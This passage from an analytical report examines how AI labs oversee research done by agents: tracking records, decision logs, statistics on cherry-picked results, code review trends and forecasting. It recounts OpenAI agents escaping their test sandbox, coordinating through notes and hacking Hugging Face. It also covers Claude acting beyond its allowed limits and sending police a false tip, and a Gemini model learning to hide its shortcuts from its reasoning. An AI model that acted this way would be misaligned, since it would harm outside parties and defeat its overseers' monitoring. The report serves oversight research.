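The first three groups contain only problems that someone thought of in advance, and the random sample gives her a chance of finding others. If she spends five of her 20 daily readings on it, and an unforeseen fault affects one in ten of the remaining decisions, she has about a 41% chance of seeing the fault on any one day and a 93% chance over five days. Random sampling is therefore useful for finding a fault that slowly distorts results, but much too slow for one that can damage other people's systems overnight.

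### What current records include

OpenAI's September report, a detailed public account of agent use at an AI company, includes agents started by other agents in its counts of each researcher's agents. The company can therefore trace at least some agents through their parent agents to a person, and this link is one of the harder items in the table to record.

The same report says the company's metrics cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because researchers' tools change so quickly. It does not give a percentage. Incomplete coverage matters little for estimating a trend, but a safety officer needs to know about the uncounted use. It probably involves a disproportionate share of new tools, whose faults people know least about.

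The outcome data are also incomplete. OpenAI calculated its agents' success rates only from tasks whose outcome it could establish. That is reasonable for a chart, but a supervisor would also want to see the tasks with uncertain outcomes, since someone may already be building on their results.

Supervisors may also be losing an informal way to learn about problems with experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main support channel also fell. Researchers presumably get help faster from agents, but a support team that hears the same complaint from five people can tell that something shared has broken. If five agents each fix the problem separately, people may not notice the common cause.

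Many researchers track individual experiments with tools such as Weights & Biases and MLflow. A few lines in the training script create a record of the run, and the script then sends its settings, scores and files to a database. These tools can also store the code version and show whether a run is in progress, finished or failed. They record data, code changes and state well, provided the script logs them.

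Both trackers are less suited to recording who did what. If an agent works under a researcher's account, the tracker normally records the researcher's name. MLflow can group runs under a parent run, but the parent run doesn't necessarily identify the agent that launched them. Neither tool ordinarily records what a run had permission to do. A run's purpose and any departures from the plan appear only if someone writes them down.

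A bigger weakness is that the tracker records an experiment only if its script opens a run. Agents now write many of these scripts, so the record's completeness depends partly on the agents it is meant to track. Users can also delete runs, and someone tidying up is likely to delete the failed ones first.

The software that assigns jobs to machines, by contrast, lists every job that goes through it, with the account, the machines and the start and end times, but records little about the experiment itself. A lab could link these records to the tracker's by giving each job a number at launch and using that number in the tracker, the agent's log and the bill. It could also require every job to have a stated purpose and a responsible person before it starts. People would find this annoying for quick tests, so it would help if agents filled in these details and their runs inherited the responsible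 person from the parent run.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report let readers reconstruct who knew what.

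| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs were leaving each other notes on a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission | One team saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents' network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the notes; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
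| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity made the service fail | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, but the leaders in charge did not know about the notes or their significance |
| 7 July | Staff restarted the security tests | They had repaired the known weaknesses |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert from these days |
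| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated but did not yet see a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken | The two companies compared evidence and connected the incidents |

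Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself. In an announcement quoted by Cyber Daily, it said that an autonomous agent system was responsible but that the model behind it was "still not known". For four days after the announcement, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had carried out the attack, and OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own.

The raw logs were good enough for OpenAI's technical report to date many of the agents' actions to the minute, including the first note on 12 May, and the investigators could read the agents' reasoning. But the knowledge was split among the team that saw the notes in May, the responders who found them in June and the leaders who handled the failure in July. If the record for these tests had included departures from plan, the leaders could have learned of the earlier sightings before the tests restarted.

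It is less clear that they would have acted differently. The responders on 27 June knew about the notes, and the advice was still that the run could continue. That looks more like a failure to understand what the activity meant or where it was heading than a failure of perception. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have prompted a faster response.

The information also came far too late. The agents started running code in an outside customer's application on the cloud platform Modal about 32 hours after regaining internet access on 8 July. They obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems after about three days. The alert that led to the discovery came after eleven and a half days and concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network.

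Two gaps in the records probably made things worse. OpenAI's AI monitors, which read agents' reasoning, covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Many research jobs also shared one set of credentials for the internal service. Shared credentials make it harder to tell from an access log which run did something. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July.

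Keeping a complete inventory was hard even when staff were shutting the models down. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the model family behind most of the intrusion had stopped. On 29 July, they found one more saved copy of a model from that family still running. It had little traffic, so it would have been easy to miss in a list sorted by computing power.

OpenAI has since made reasoning monitors compulsory for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was the less active of the two models in the intrusion. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or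 task, which will require an accurate record of all three.

An hour is a great improvement on eleven days, and the new rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run. On 27 June, staff let the run continue although they had not fully worked out what was happening. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if the alert had counted as severe.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may do less well on new kinds of behaviour.

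The evidence for the earlier months comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. That excludes the sighting in May, the advice in June and the response on 5 July. OpenAI's account of these earlier events is believable because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders have not had the same chance to check whether anyone else knew.

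### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude, without approval, ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around limits on its access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

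In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. During an automated test, it made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out, and one page had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description around the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

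The transcript preserved what Claude had written, so the difficulty was again in noticing it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude sent the tip on 18 July and that the police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept it from reaching an investigator, which limited the harm before anyone at Anthropic could. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

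A list of departures from plan would not have helped much here, because software comparing Claude's actions with its instructions might have found nothing wrong. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A supervisor who looked at the permissions before the test began would have had a better chance of spotting the problem, because an agent that can fill in forms on random live websites will eventually find one with real consequences.

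Anthropic's automatic blocking system might not have caught the tip either. The company says the system looks for escapes and unexpected internet access, but this test was supposed to use live websites.

Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches similar actions. This restriction is sensible because the harm takes only seconds, but researchers cannot run evaluations that need the live web until it is lifted.

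## Why were those experiments chosen, and do supervisors understand?

A supervisor can know about every run without comprehending why the agents launched it or what its result shows. The OpenAI staff who responded to the alert on 27 June were in this position, because they had found the agents' notes but had not fully worked out what the notes meant.

The software that launches runs automatically produces much of an inventory of them, but a person or system has to write down why those runs were chosen. The supervisor then has to understand the reasons well enough to disagree with them.

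### What a decision record contains

A decision record is a note of why an agent or a person chose an experiment, what else they considered and how many attempts they made. The entries below describe an imaginary decision from the overnight example to compare worked proofs with ordinary training data.

| Item | Example entry | What a supervisor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Replacing a fifth of the data with proofs raises the mathematics score by at least one point | Tell whether the result answers the original question |
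| Alternatives rejected | More textbook exercises, because the team has too few; longer training, because it costs twice as much | Revive an idea that the agents dismissed for a bad reason |
| Selection rule | Highest score on test set 2 once all the runs finish | Notice if an agent changed the test or stopped early |
| Number of attempts | 15 mixtures, one run each | Judge how far luck could explain the best score |
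| Earlier results relied on | Run 9, in which short proofs worked as well as long ones | Find every conclusion that depends on run 9 if it proves faulty |
| Rival explanations | The model formats its answers in a way the scorer accepts more often | Ask for the check that would rule this out |
| What the result changes | A gain of one point or more leads to a larger training run; anything less ends the project | Refuse experiments that could not change the plan |

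An agent should write down the hypothesis, the selection rule and the consequences before the run starts, because it is easy to find a hypothesis that fits a result you have already seen. The number of attempts can only be recorded at the end, and the lab should take it from job records rather than from the agent's own account.

The list of rejected alternatives can reveal a narrow pattern of choices that no single decision shows. Messeri and Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can encourage scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and questions crowd out the rest. If all of a lab's agents run on the same model, they may well favour the same kinds of experiments. Each choice could look reasonable to the supervisor who approves it, but a month of rejected alternatives would show that the agents never pick,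 say, a change to the model's architecture. The list won't include ideas that never occur to the agents, so people still need to propose some of their own.

A full record for every decision would take too long to read. One line is enough for a five-minute test, while an experiment that takes a week of computing should have all seven items. If the entries are as short as those in the table, a supervisor could read the record in about a minute and spend the rest of the time thinking about it.

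### How 100 useless changes produce a winner

In the overnight example, luck alone could put the best of 15 useless mixtures ahead of ordinary data, and the lead grows with the number of attempts. Suppose agents try 100 changes to the training data, none of which makes any difference. The scores still vary by chance, with a standard error of 0.4 points, which is about what a test of 15,600 questions gives when a model gets half of them right.

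The agents report the change with the highest score. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 0.4 points, the reported change will therefore appear to gain an average of 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point, even though it has no effect.

| Useless changes tried | Average lead of the best one, in points | Lead that the best one would exceed only 5% of the time |
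|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If the agents planned one change and tried only that, a lead of one point is strong evidence, because luck would produce it less than 1% of the time. If they tried 100 changes, a supervisor should expect a lead that large even if none of the changes does anything. The winning run's score and chart look the same either way, so a supervisor who sees only that run cannot tell how many changes the agents tried. These figures assume that the lab has measured the baseline score very precisely. If that score comes from a single run, luck can produce even larger leads.

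In practice, some of the changes will probably help a little and others will hurt a little. Suppose their real effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best-looking change would then lead by about 1.1 points on average, but only about 0.2 points of that would be real. Choosing that change would still be sensible, since it is the best bet available. But it would be a mistake to believe the full 1.1-point lead, which could persuade an executive to pay for a much larger training run.

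Attempts can also be hidden inside runs. An agent might train five models, save five copies of each during training and score every copy under four different rules. That gives it 100 scores to choose from, but a complete inventory would list only five runs. Scores from the same run tend to be similar, so luck would give the best score a smaller lead than it would among 100 independent attempts, but the lead would still be between 0.5 and 1 point. The supervisor therefore needs to know how many scores the agent compared, as well as how many runs it made.

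The lab should repeat the winning change from new random starting points, as in the overnight example, and test it on questions that weren't used to choose it. Repeating the change takes little compute compared with scaling up a false result. A useless change that first won by luck will, on average, show no gain in these new tests. Reusing the old questions is riskier because the change may have won partly by suiting them.

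The number of attempts is likely to grow. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam describes AI research as largely a game of improving a few proxy metrics, which stand in for what researchers really want. He thinks most improvements in these metrics have led to more powerful models. He also lists trying very diverse approaches at small scale among the opportunities that current models have opened up. But the more approaches agents try against the same few metrics, the less supervisors can conclude from the best score alone.

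### The reason an agent gives and the reason it chose

An agent's stated reason for choosing an experiment is the explanation it writes, while its actual reason is whatever factors would have changed the choice if they had been different. The two often match, but a decision record contains only the stated reason.

Suppose an agent writes that it chose short proofs because a small model can learn from them more easily. It may instead have noticed that the scorer cuts off long answers, so a model trained on short proofs loses fewer marks. Both explanations lead to the same experiment and score, but they suggest different next steps. If short proofs are easier to learn from, the gain should remain when the scorer accepts long answers. If the gain came from avoiding the cut-off, it will disappear, and the lab will have learned only about its scorer.

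An accident at Google shows how far a model's written reasoning can diverge from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that was meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

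Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed a growing part of the problem. Even at the start, roughly one shortcut in nine went unmentioned, which already made supervision harder. These numbers come from one training run, so other models may be much better or worse. The direction of the change is more likely to generalise, because penalising a model for reporting something encourages it to stop reporting it.

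Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same caution should apply to decision records. If a lab trained its agents to produce records that supervisors approve of, the agents could learn to leave out the embarrassing parts. Supervisors can still reject an experiment because of what its record shows, but the lab should keep those rejections out of training.

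Labs can test a stated reason by replaying the decision. Suppose an agent says it chose a mixture because run 9 showed that short proofs work well. The lab restores the project to the moment before the choice and lets the agent choose 20 times, then does the same with run 9 removed. If the agent picks the mixture 18 times with run 9 and 17 times without it, run 9 probably had little effect on the choice. If it picks the mixture only 4 times without run 9, the stated reason is much more plausible.

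Replays can mislead when an agent has two good reasons for a decision, because removing either one may leave the decision unchanged. They also use computing power, and an agent may behave differently if it can tell that the situation is artificial. Selsam worries that models are getting good at recognising when people are watching them, and that they may already be close to slanting their advice on alignment according to how supervisors will react. Though unproven, these worries are a good reason to run the replays on ordinary decisions in the project's normal setting, without announcing them.

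### Drift that code review misses

Reasons matter for code changes as well as for experiments. Reviewers usually look at a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. In *Beyond the 'Diff'*, Casserini and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic entropy" for what they argue can happen when agents make a series of changes that each look correct while the system as a whole moves away from its design.

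They illustrate it with an imaginary website whose design requires every database request to pass through one module. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster. The agent stores recent results in memory, which is sensible, but it fills that store by querying the database directly. The code works, passes its tests and makes the site faster. The diff shows one new import and one query, and neither looks alarming. But the agent's plan includes querying the database directly to save time, which breaks the design rule.

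Casserini and colleagues also worry about agents that tidy up ugly old code without knowing why it is there. A delay that looks pointless may prevent a rare fault that nobody wrote down. AI research has plenty of code like this. An agent might delete a slow, clumsy filter from a data script because the script runs without it. If the filter kept test questions out of the training data, the next model will be trained on some of the answers, and its score will rise. A supervisor would see a few deleted lines in the diff and a better result, and would have little reason to look further.

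Later work does not always correct such problems. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) looked at pairs of changes, both written by agents, in which the first had introduced a departure in how a function handled inputs or errors. The departure remained unchanged after the second change in 85.9% of cases, and the second change rewrote the function in only 6.9%. In about a fifth of cases, the departure survived and also bore directly on a test that the second change failed. An AI model made these judgements, and each chain had only two changes. In a project with hundreds of changes, departures would have more time to accumulate, but someone would also have more chances to notice them.

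Casserini and colleagues propose giving agents the design rules in a form that software can check, recording the agents' plans and actions, and drawing them as a graph that a reviewer can read beside the diff. They have not tested this with reviewers. The rules seem the most useful part, because they do not depend on the agent describing its plans honestly. A lab could ban test questions from training sets, then check every new dataset for them, whatever the agent's reason for the change. The recorded plans are more useful for problems that nobody thought to write a rule for.

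### Code, review and judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on its own research in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase overstates the gain in productivity, but people still have to understand the extra code. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day checking the code they merged would need the whole working day to check eight times as much at the same pace.

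Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck inside the company, and warns that review could hold back AI development as a whole if people cannot keep up with Claude. The bottleneck is frustrating, but it means somebody still looks at the work before it goes ahead. Supervisors risk losing awareness of the work when a lab removes the bottleneck by letting them approve work without reading it.

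An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects. When Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them, all of which had passed the checks in use at the time. Website bugs tend to be noticed because something breaks and users complain, but a bug in an experiment may only produce a wrong number that looks plausible. A reviewer that looks for coding errors also may not assess whether the experiment was worth running.

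The company also reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. Anthropic counts a session as successful if another instance of Claude judges that it clearly succeeded without needing corrections. A researcher who misses an error doesn't correct it, so some sessions with overlooked errors could count as successes. The rise is so large that better work from Claude probably explains most of it, but the measure cannot distinguish better work from a decline in researchers' attention.

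Supervisors need to understand some changes less deeply than others. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. At ten minutes each, reading all the fixes would take about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. Because the goal was to reduce the error rate, the engineer could instead track that rate and read a sample of the fixes for side effects. This is less often possible in research, because the score an agent improves is often only a rough guide to what the lab wants to know.

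Anthropic has also tested whether Claude makes better research choices than people. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found a moment in each when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

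The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. The second figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way because it is based on 129 moments.

The choice of cases strongly affects what the test result means. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and it says the result is not a like-for-like comparison of judgement. In a footnote, it reports that when it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

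Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate of how Claude would do across a whole project. If one choice in ten were a detour, Claude would win about 24% of the time. More than two thirds of the choices would have to be detours for it to win more than half the time. The estimate is rough because both sets leave out ordinary moments, which are neither detours nor strong moves. The judge is also another instance of Claude and may favour suggestions that resemble its own. It could see where the researcher's path led but not where Claude's suggestion would have led.

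The results mean that a supervisor can't safely make a habit of either trusting or overruling the agent. Claude's suggestion was often better when the researcher was going wrong, but usually no better when the researcher was doing well. Researchers who are going wrong usually don't know it, so they have to compare the reasons for their own plan with the reasons for Claude's. That requires the agent to explain why it prefers its suggestion, and the researcher to know enough about the problem to judge the explanation.

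### Do fewer comments mean less understanding?

Anthropic's figures do not show how closely people read the code they approve. Public software projects offer some evidence, because anyone can see who reviewed a change and what they wrote. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

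They looked at pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that the projects accepted within eight weeks. There were between 54,000 and 162,000 of these per quarter. They sorted them into three groups: those with traces of AI use, those without, and those from "fleet" accounts, which had at least 300 pull requests accepted in at least one quarter of the study. There were 42 fleet accounts.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
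|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by another person, no trace of AI | about 78% | 79% |
| Share reviewed, traces of AI | none detected | 71% |
| Share reviewed, fleet accounts | about 50% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no trace of AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, traces of AI | none detected | 1.4 |

Over the same period, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted per quarter nearly tripled. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. The true share is higher because some AI tools leave no trace.

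When Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of regular contributors, the review rate for June 2026 is 78% for both AI-written code and other code. Without this weighting, people appear to review AI-written code less often. To see how weighting can change the rate, suppose a project with 50 contributors reviews 80 of its 100 AI-written pull requests, and a project with 5 contributors reviews 60 of its 100. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 70%. Weighting by contributors gives 78%, because the large project then counts ten times as much as the small one.

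The lower rate therefore seems to come largely from projects that produce many AI-written changes per person. Most contributors work on projects that review AI-written changes about as often as other changes. This is reassuring about review habits in general, but less so about AI labs, which are more like the small project because each person now directs a lot of agent work.

Fleet accounts submitted about 5% of the accepted pull requests in early 2024 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026, which also affects the overall review rate. Across all three groups, the share of accepted pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about 76% to 68%. Some of the fall in the fleet accounts' own review rate comes from new projects entering the data. Among repositories active throughout, that rate fell less, from around 50% to 44%. Bodkin and colleagues define fleet accounts only by how much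 they submit, so some may run simple scripts rather than AI agents.

Comments per line fell much more sharply than review rates, to less than half their former level, but pull requests also got bigger. Reviewed pull requests without traces of AI grew from an average of about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026, when those with traces averaged about 770. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, with or without traces of AI. Most of the drop in comments per line therefore comes from larger pull requests, not from fewer comments on each one.

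The change in size matters if the extra lines contain real decisions, because people are then commenting on a smaller share of what they approve. But the count includes files that software generates automatically, which nobody needs to discuss, and the data do not show how many of the extra lines are in such files.

Comments could also decrease without any loss of understanding. An AI reviewer may find the small errors first, leaving people with less to point out. The code may be cleaner. A developer may ask an agent to explain the change in a private chat, which the study's data cannot capture. It is equally possible that people look at the size of the change, see that the tests pass and approve it.

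Bodkin and colleagues say that stable figures do not prove good comprehension, nor falling figures bad comprehension. They cite earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and in which more participation in review was associated with fewer defects after release. Their results are therefore a reason to check whether reviewers understand what they approve. Researchers could check this directly by asking a sample of reviewers, soon after approval, what the change does and how it could fail. The answers would show whether one reviewer comment in 2026 reflects as much understanding as one and a half did in 2024.

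### Learning while an AI does the work

Even reviewers who read carefully need the skill to recognise a problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether working with AI affects how people acquire that skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

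The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz (p = 0.01) and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is also close to what a supervisor does when a result looks wrong.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who only had it write the code were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%.

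These groups had between two and seven members each, and people chose their own way of working, so the strongest programmers may simply have asked better questions. The overall difference between the halves with and without AI is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to them at random. Getting a clean comparison took some effort, because a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI in the first two pilot studies used it anyway.

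The experiment covers about an hour of learning, with a chat assistant built on a 2024 model. It does not show that experts lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with agents, since people spend less time composing questions, but they did not test this. Researchers who learned to train models by hand can draw on that experience when an agent's results look odd. The clearest implication for AI labs is that new staff who have only ever delegated the work may never gain that experience.

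Many developers say AI has helped them learn. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Some also described learning new skills. This fits the high scores of people who questioned the assistant, but developers' own reports are weak evidence of what they understand, because completing a task feels much the same whether or not they could explain it afterwards. Messeri and Crockett call this risk an illusion of understanding, in which scientists believe they know more about the world than they do.

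Some researchers at the labs do not claim to understand the details. Selsam writes in his statement that people are losing "the ability and the will" to make research that models drive fully their own. He says technical colleagues across the field increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code himself. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

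Two people cannot speak for a whole company, and Selsam was making a case about the dangers of AI. But he has worked on AI for over fifteen years and on OpenAI's models for almost five, and he was describing his own habits, which he knows well. People can also understand research without reading the code. The head of a large human team rarely reads code either, and relies on people who do. Selsam's remark about perception is more troubling, because if researchers learn what their experiments show mainly through the models that ran them, a mistake by the model can affect both the result and what people know about it.

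### Are agents' logs better than people's?

There is a good case that supervisors could understand agents' decisions better than they understood those of human colleagues. People often choose experiments in casual conversation, write down only some of what they tried, and soon forget why they dropped the rest. An agent's log can preserve every command, result and draft plan in order, so someone who joins a project late can read how each choice came about without tracking down whoever made it.

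Anthropic's test of next steps depended on such logs, because the company needed a record of the work up to a given moment to test what a model would have done next. It had records for more than 250 moments. Logs also make it possible to rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a meeting between human researchers. This makes agents' decisions easier to experiment on than human decisions, an advantage that may turn out to be more valuable than the written explanations.

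Agents can also gather evidence for an explanation more easily than people can. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found one debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the crash reliably, and confirmed a fix. An engineer who doubts the explanation can switch the option on and see whether the jobs crash. Such checks give a supervisor good reason to accept a cause without following every step that led to it.

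However, the researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed found that full logs did not make understanding easy in practice. Length is part of the problem, and the Google accident shows that a complete log can still omit the real reason for an action. Logs are therefore better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. For example, they can show that an agent tried 100 variants, switched tests after the sixtieth and reported only the winner, whatever explanation it wrote.

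Labs can build decision records that separate logged facts from the agent's claims. Software can use the log to fill in the number of attempts, the changes of test and the earlier results that the agent opened. The agent supplies the hypothesis, the rival explanations and its reasons, which the supervisor treats as claims to check. For a few important decisions each week, the supervisor could write down what they think the agents tried and why, then compare that with the log. This takes a few minutes and would show whether they still understand the project. Bodkin and colleagues would go further and have outside auditors question teams about their work.

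## Where is the research heading, and can supervisors foresee it?

A supervisor who has read an agent's decision record knows why the agent chose an experiment. To decide whether the work should continue, the supervisor also has to project where it is heading. A lab can check whether its supervisors can do this by asking them to predict results.

### Runs, lines of experiments and new models

How far ahead a supervisor has to look depends on the decision.

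| What to foresee | Quantities to follow | Signs of a change in direction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a run will end (hours to weeks) | Score against the expected curve; computing power used and still needed; spread between identical runs | Progress flattens early; the score jumps; scores on two similar tests move apart | Stop the run, let it finish or extend it |
| What a line of experiments is converging on (days to months) | Size of each confirmed gain; attempts per gain; computing power spent on each idea | Gains shrink, appear on only one test, or come from fewer and fewer ideas | Fund the work, redirect it or close it |
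| What the next model will be able and inclined to do (months) | Capability scores and how fast they rise; how well the model predicts text; how often saved copies deceive people or take shortcuts | Several measures leave their trend together; tests become too easy; a bad habit grows during training | Prepare safeguards, slow the work, change the training or hold back a release |

Runs are the easiest to project because labs have many earlier ones to compare them with. Suppose each doubling of training time cut the error rate by a tenth in past runs. A run with 40% errors after one hour should then have 36% after two hours, 32% after four and 26% after sixteen. If the researcher needs 20%, she can see at the fourth hour that a sixteen-hour run will miss it and that reaching it would take about four days. If the error rate suddenly falls to 15% instead, she should look for test questions in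 the training data before trusting the result.

A line of experiments has a less regular curve, but a lead can still extrapolate from its confirmed gains. Suppose work on training data added 1 point in the first week, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third. If the gains keep halving, all future work will add only another 0.25 points in total, and the machines would probably be more useful for other work. The lead also needs to know what the experiments are converging on besides a higher score. If the winning mixtures in the proofs example contain shorter and shorter proofs, the work is heading towards a model that writes short answers, even if nobody intended that.

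The next model is the hardest thing for supervisors to predict. They need to forecast its abilities and its inclinations separately, because a model can become better at research without becoming more honest about its research.

### How much warning is enough?

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a lab has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The time left before research reaches one is:

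time to threshold = remaining distance ÷ rate of progress

The low estimate of this time must be longer than the lab needs to notice the approach, decide what to do and do it. Warning time is the time left after someone notices, so it must be long enough to decide and act.

Suppose a threshold is 15 points away on an index of model ability that has been rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, the lab has 12 months before it reaches the threshold. If agents speed up the research so that the index rises 1.9 times as fast, the lab has 6.3 months. At 2.8 times the old rate, it has 4.3 months.

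Suppose also that the lab runs its full set of tests every three months, so a change can go unseen for that long. Executives then take a month to decide, and engineers take two months to strengthen the safeguards, for a total of six months. At 1.9 times the old rate, the safeguards are ready about a week before the model crosses the threshold. At 2.8 times, they are more than seven weeks late. If 2.8 is a realistic possibility, the lab fails the condition even though its best estimate looks fine.

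Monthly tests would cut the total to four months, which just fits. Otherwise the lab has to start earlier, when the threshold is still 21 points away, because six months at 2.8 times the old rate brings as much progress as 16.8 months at the old rate.

This calculation assumes that the new rate stays constant. If the rate doubled over a year, the 6.3 months would become 5.4 and the 4.3 months would become 3.8, so the lab would be slightly late even with monthly tests. The lab therefore needs to know the current rate of progress, how uncertain that estimate is, and whether the rate is still rising.

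### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The figures of 1.9 and 2.8 come from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

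METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating them by events such as the day most employees could first use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who followed only public releases would have seen a smaller change and seen it later.

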